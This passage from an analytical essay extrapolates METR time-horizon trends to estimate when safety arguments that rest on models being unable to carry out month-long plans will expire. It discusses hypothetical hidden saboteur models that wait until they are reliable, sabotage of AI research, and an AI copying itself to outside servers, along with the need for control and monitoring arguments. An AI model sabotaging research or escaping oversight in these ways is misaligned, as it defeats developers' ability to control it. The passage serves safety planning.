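where *D* is the doubling time in months, *T* is the threshold and *h* is the current horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27 hours that METR reported. That is 2.6 doublings. The table counts from 20 November 2026, when METR published the figure.

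| Horizon to reach | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

All four dates are extrapolations from a trend on software tasks, and nobody has measured a horizon close to one work-month (167 hours). METR originally projected that horizon for 2030. Horizons have since grown so much that the projected date would move up to 2028 even if growth returned to its old rate.

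People who dispute these dates may be disputing either the level or the rate. Suppose that the horizon for the work that matters is *c* times shorter than the measured one. Then

$$D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{cT}{h}\right)=D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)+D\times\log_2 c$$

The error adds the same number of months to every threshold. Naam found that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it adds 18 months at the faster rate and moves the work-month from September 2027 to March 2029. (Naam's ratio is for 80% horizons. At 50% the gap seemed to be somewhere between 8 and 13 times, which would add 11 to 13 months.)

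A longer doubling time lengthens the whole wait in proportion, so it delays distant thresholds more than near ones. Raising the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 nearly doubles the wait, which adds 9 months for tasks that take a person a month of work and 21 months for tasks that take a year. Someone who thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work therefore has a reason to postpone the forecast dates by a year or two, but not to stop forecasting.

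Uncertainty about the current time horizon is large compared with the shorter waits. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, about as many as it takes to get from 27 hours to a work-month.

#### The success rate behind the date

These dates mark when a model would complete such a task half the time. Most safety arguments would stop holding earlier, because a developer can say that a model cannot carry out a month-long plan only if the model's chance of success is very low.

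An agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 1.4% chance of completing a work-month task if it fails at a constant rate, but a 17 to 25% chance on logistic curves. If the argument requires that chance to be below 1%, it has already expired under both assumptions. If the argument allows a chance of up to 5%, it has already expired on the logistic curves. With a constant failure rate, it will expire when the horizon reaches 39 hours, which would take about two months at the faster doubling rate.

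A hidden saboteur that needed to be reliable might wait until its 80% horizon, rather than its 50% horizon, was long enough for the task. The 80% horizon is a fifth to a tenth as long, so waiting would add 8 to 12 months before the argument expires. But the developer cannot count on the model to judge its own chances correctly or to wait.

The 80% horizon may also be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) pointed out that Opus 4.6 seemed to lie on a slower, straight trend for 80% horizons going back to OpenAI's o3. Part of this difference may come from the curve-fitting, because METR found that its logistic curve tends to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% horizons for recent models. METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow them.

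### Forecasts that missed in both directions

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5's horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a pace that would bring the longest to somewhat under 20 hours. To allow for faster recent growth, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

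Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is very close to the original median and almost two doublings short of the revision. This does not settle which forecast was better, because the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones and the year is not quite over. But one surprising model led an experienced forecaster to raise her estimate by two doublings, and later measurements have not so far supported the increase.

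Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had seemed to be reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

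The scenario *AI 2027* projected faster growth in time horizons, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the scenario's curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026, nearly two doublings below the curve.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted, as a best guess, that growth in time horizons would start to slow that year and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. METR's November estimate shows no clear slowdown, but it is too early to check the prediction for 2027.

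People who follow the subject closely made these errors of up to two doublings in forecasts of a year or less. Two doublings multiply the horizon by four and take about seven months at the current rate. A safety argument with a smaller margin than this depends on more accurate forecasts than its writers can make.

### What could slow or speed up the trend

We have no theory that predicts when the trend will end. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts, and the gap widens further into the future. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the best models reach a work-month in 8.7 months and a work-year in 17. If each takes 10% longer, they reach them in 10.3 and 29 months. The shape of the curve therefore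 matters little to a safety argument that covers the next few months, but much more to one that covers 2028.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that companies may no longer be able to improve models by expanding reinforcement learning as quickly as they did in 2024 and 2025. It could grow quickly then because it started as a small share of the computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, companies can expand it only as fast as they buy chips. *METR Time Horizons* gives this reason for its forecast.

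Acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on another test that gave models no outside tools, although the data were sparse. Skills that are hard to grade automatically, such as judging which experiment is worth sabotaging, may be improving more slowly.

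Naam thinks AI is improving more slowly at real work as a whole than benchmarks suggest, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much less between June and October 2026 than forecasts had implied. However, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in November, which suggests faster growth. If the success curve kept the slope that the later figures imply, the horizon doubled about two and a half times in those eight months, or about once every three months. Staff may have changed which tasks they delegated, so neither comparison is a reliable measure of growth.

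#### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect time horizons to grow faster is that AI now does part of the research that lengthens them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI researchers that outperform the best human ones to arrive in 2027. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given this only an even chance before 2029.

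Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has already doubled the pace, the recent 3.6-month doubling time may include part of this effect, in which case doubling the rate again would count that part twice. The trend speeds up further only if better AI keeps adding to the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

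The second step could fail if researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of this bottleneck, but that it could still slow progress later. Some new methods might also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would have to wait for more chips.

#### Whether a work-year is harder than a work-month

The formula counts another 3.6 doublings between a work-month and a work-year, but Cotra doubts that this gap is real. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the last. But a month-long software project divides quite well, and almost every project that takes years of work is a collection of smaller ones. Cotra suggests that agents able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing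 the others.

If a year-long project can be split into 80-hour tasks that AI consistently completes, AI could be able to take on such projects less than 22 months from now. If "consistently" means four times in five, AI would reach an 80-hour horizon in 14 to 18 months at the faster rate. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole. Dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. METR's tasks cannot test this, since they are all self-contained and most months-long human work involves collaboration.

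### Expiry dates in practice

Anthropic's four risk reports appeared roughly four, two and four months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about half in two months and slightly more than double in four. Developers who publish this often can barely keep up with the trend.

The reports also describe models that are no longer new. The pilot report of 28 October 2025 assessed Claude Opus 4, whose horizon METR puts at 1 hour 41 minutes. Less than two months later, METR measured its successor, Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Outside review adds to the delay. METR's review on automated research, published on 5 November 2026, assessed the models of mid-July. If the trend held, time horizons doubled once in between.

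Unreleased models make the delay longer. METR's public record covers only public models, and METR warns against treating it as complete. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 the record had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. But a model can sabotage a company's research as soon as staff start using it, even before its release. If a company's best internal model is *L* months ahead of the public ones, its horizon is 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as long, where *D* is the doubling time in months. A three-month lead would turn a 27-hour horizon into a 48-hour one.

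METR tried to allow for this when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. It assessed whether that model or near-future models posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). A conclusion that also covers near-future models can remain valid through some progress before anyone has to repeat the tests.

With a margin of *m* doublings and an internal lead of *L* months, the time for which a developer can use the argument is

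$$\text{usable months}=D\times\left(\log_2\frac{T}{h}-m\right)-L$$

The next table uses a margin of two doublings, as large as the misses described above, and an assumed lead of three months.

| Threshold | Usable time at 3.6 months per doubling | Usable time at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | Already expired | 1.4 months |
| Work-year | 12 months | 26 months |

Choosing the threshold is harder than calculating when models will reach it. According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, METR has suggested tens of hours for substantially automating AI research and one month for catastrophic harm to society. Public models reached the lower end of the first of these at about the time METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The essay expresses doubt that the extrapolation will hold, and that the unusual productivity of Isaac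 Newton or James Watt could be described as a long time horizon.

That objection is fair when the threshold is for "catastrophe" in general, but a developer can partly answer it by naming a specific harm. If the harm is an AI system copying itself to outside servers and paying for them itself, for example, the developer could estimate how long a skilled person would need for the hardest unavoidable step, then check the estimate with direct tests of that step. The developer would then need the horizon trend only to predict when to repeat the tests.

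Progress may be faster than the trend, so besides setting an expiry date, the developer has to name events that require new tests immediately, such as a larger training run, a scaffold that greatly improves scores or a fall in the measured doubling time. Another such event is the test suite reaching its limit, because a suite that cannot measure a time horizon of 40 hours cannot show that a model has reached it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release.

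Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. With the two-doubling margin, a developer relying on the work-month threshold would need to detect a horizon of about 42 hours. Timing two people on each of fifty tasks of that length would take 4,200 hours of skilled work, or 25 months for one person.

A trigger also has to be clear enough for people to agree on when it has been met. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a trigger in Anthropic's safety policy for the pace of research. It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had read only the redacted version of METR's report, thought it already had. A trigger that compares a published test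 score with a fixed number would leave less room for disagreement.

When the argument expires, the developer needs a replacement that already works. This would usually be a control argument, which relies on monitoring and containment that take time to build and test. If that takes six months, the work has to start at least six months before the expiry date. For the work-month threshold, with the margin and lead assumed here, both rates in the table leave less than six months.
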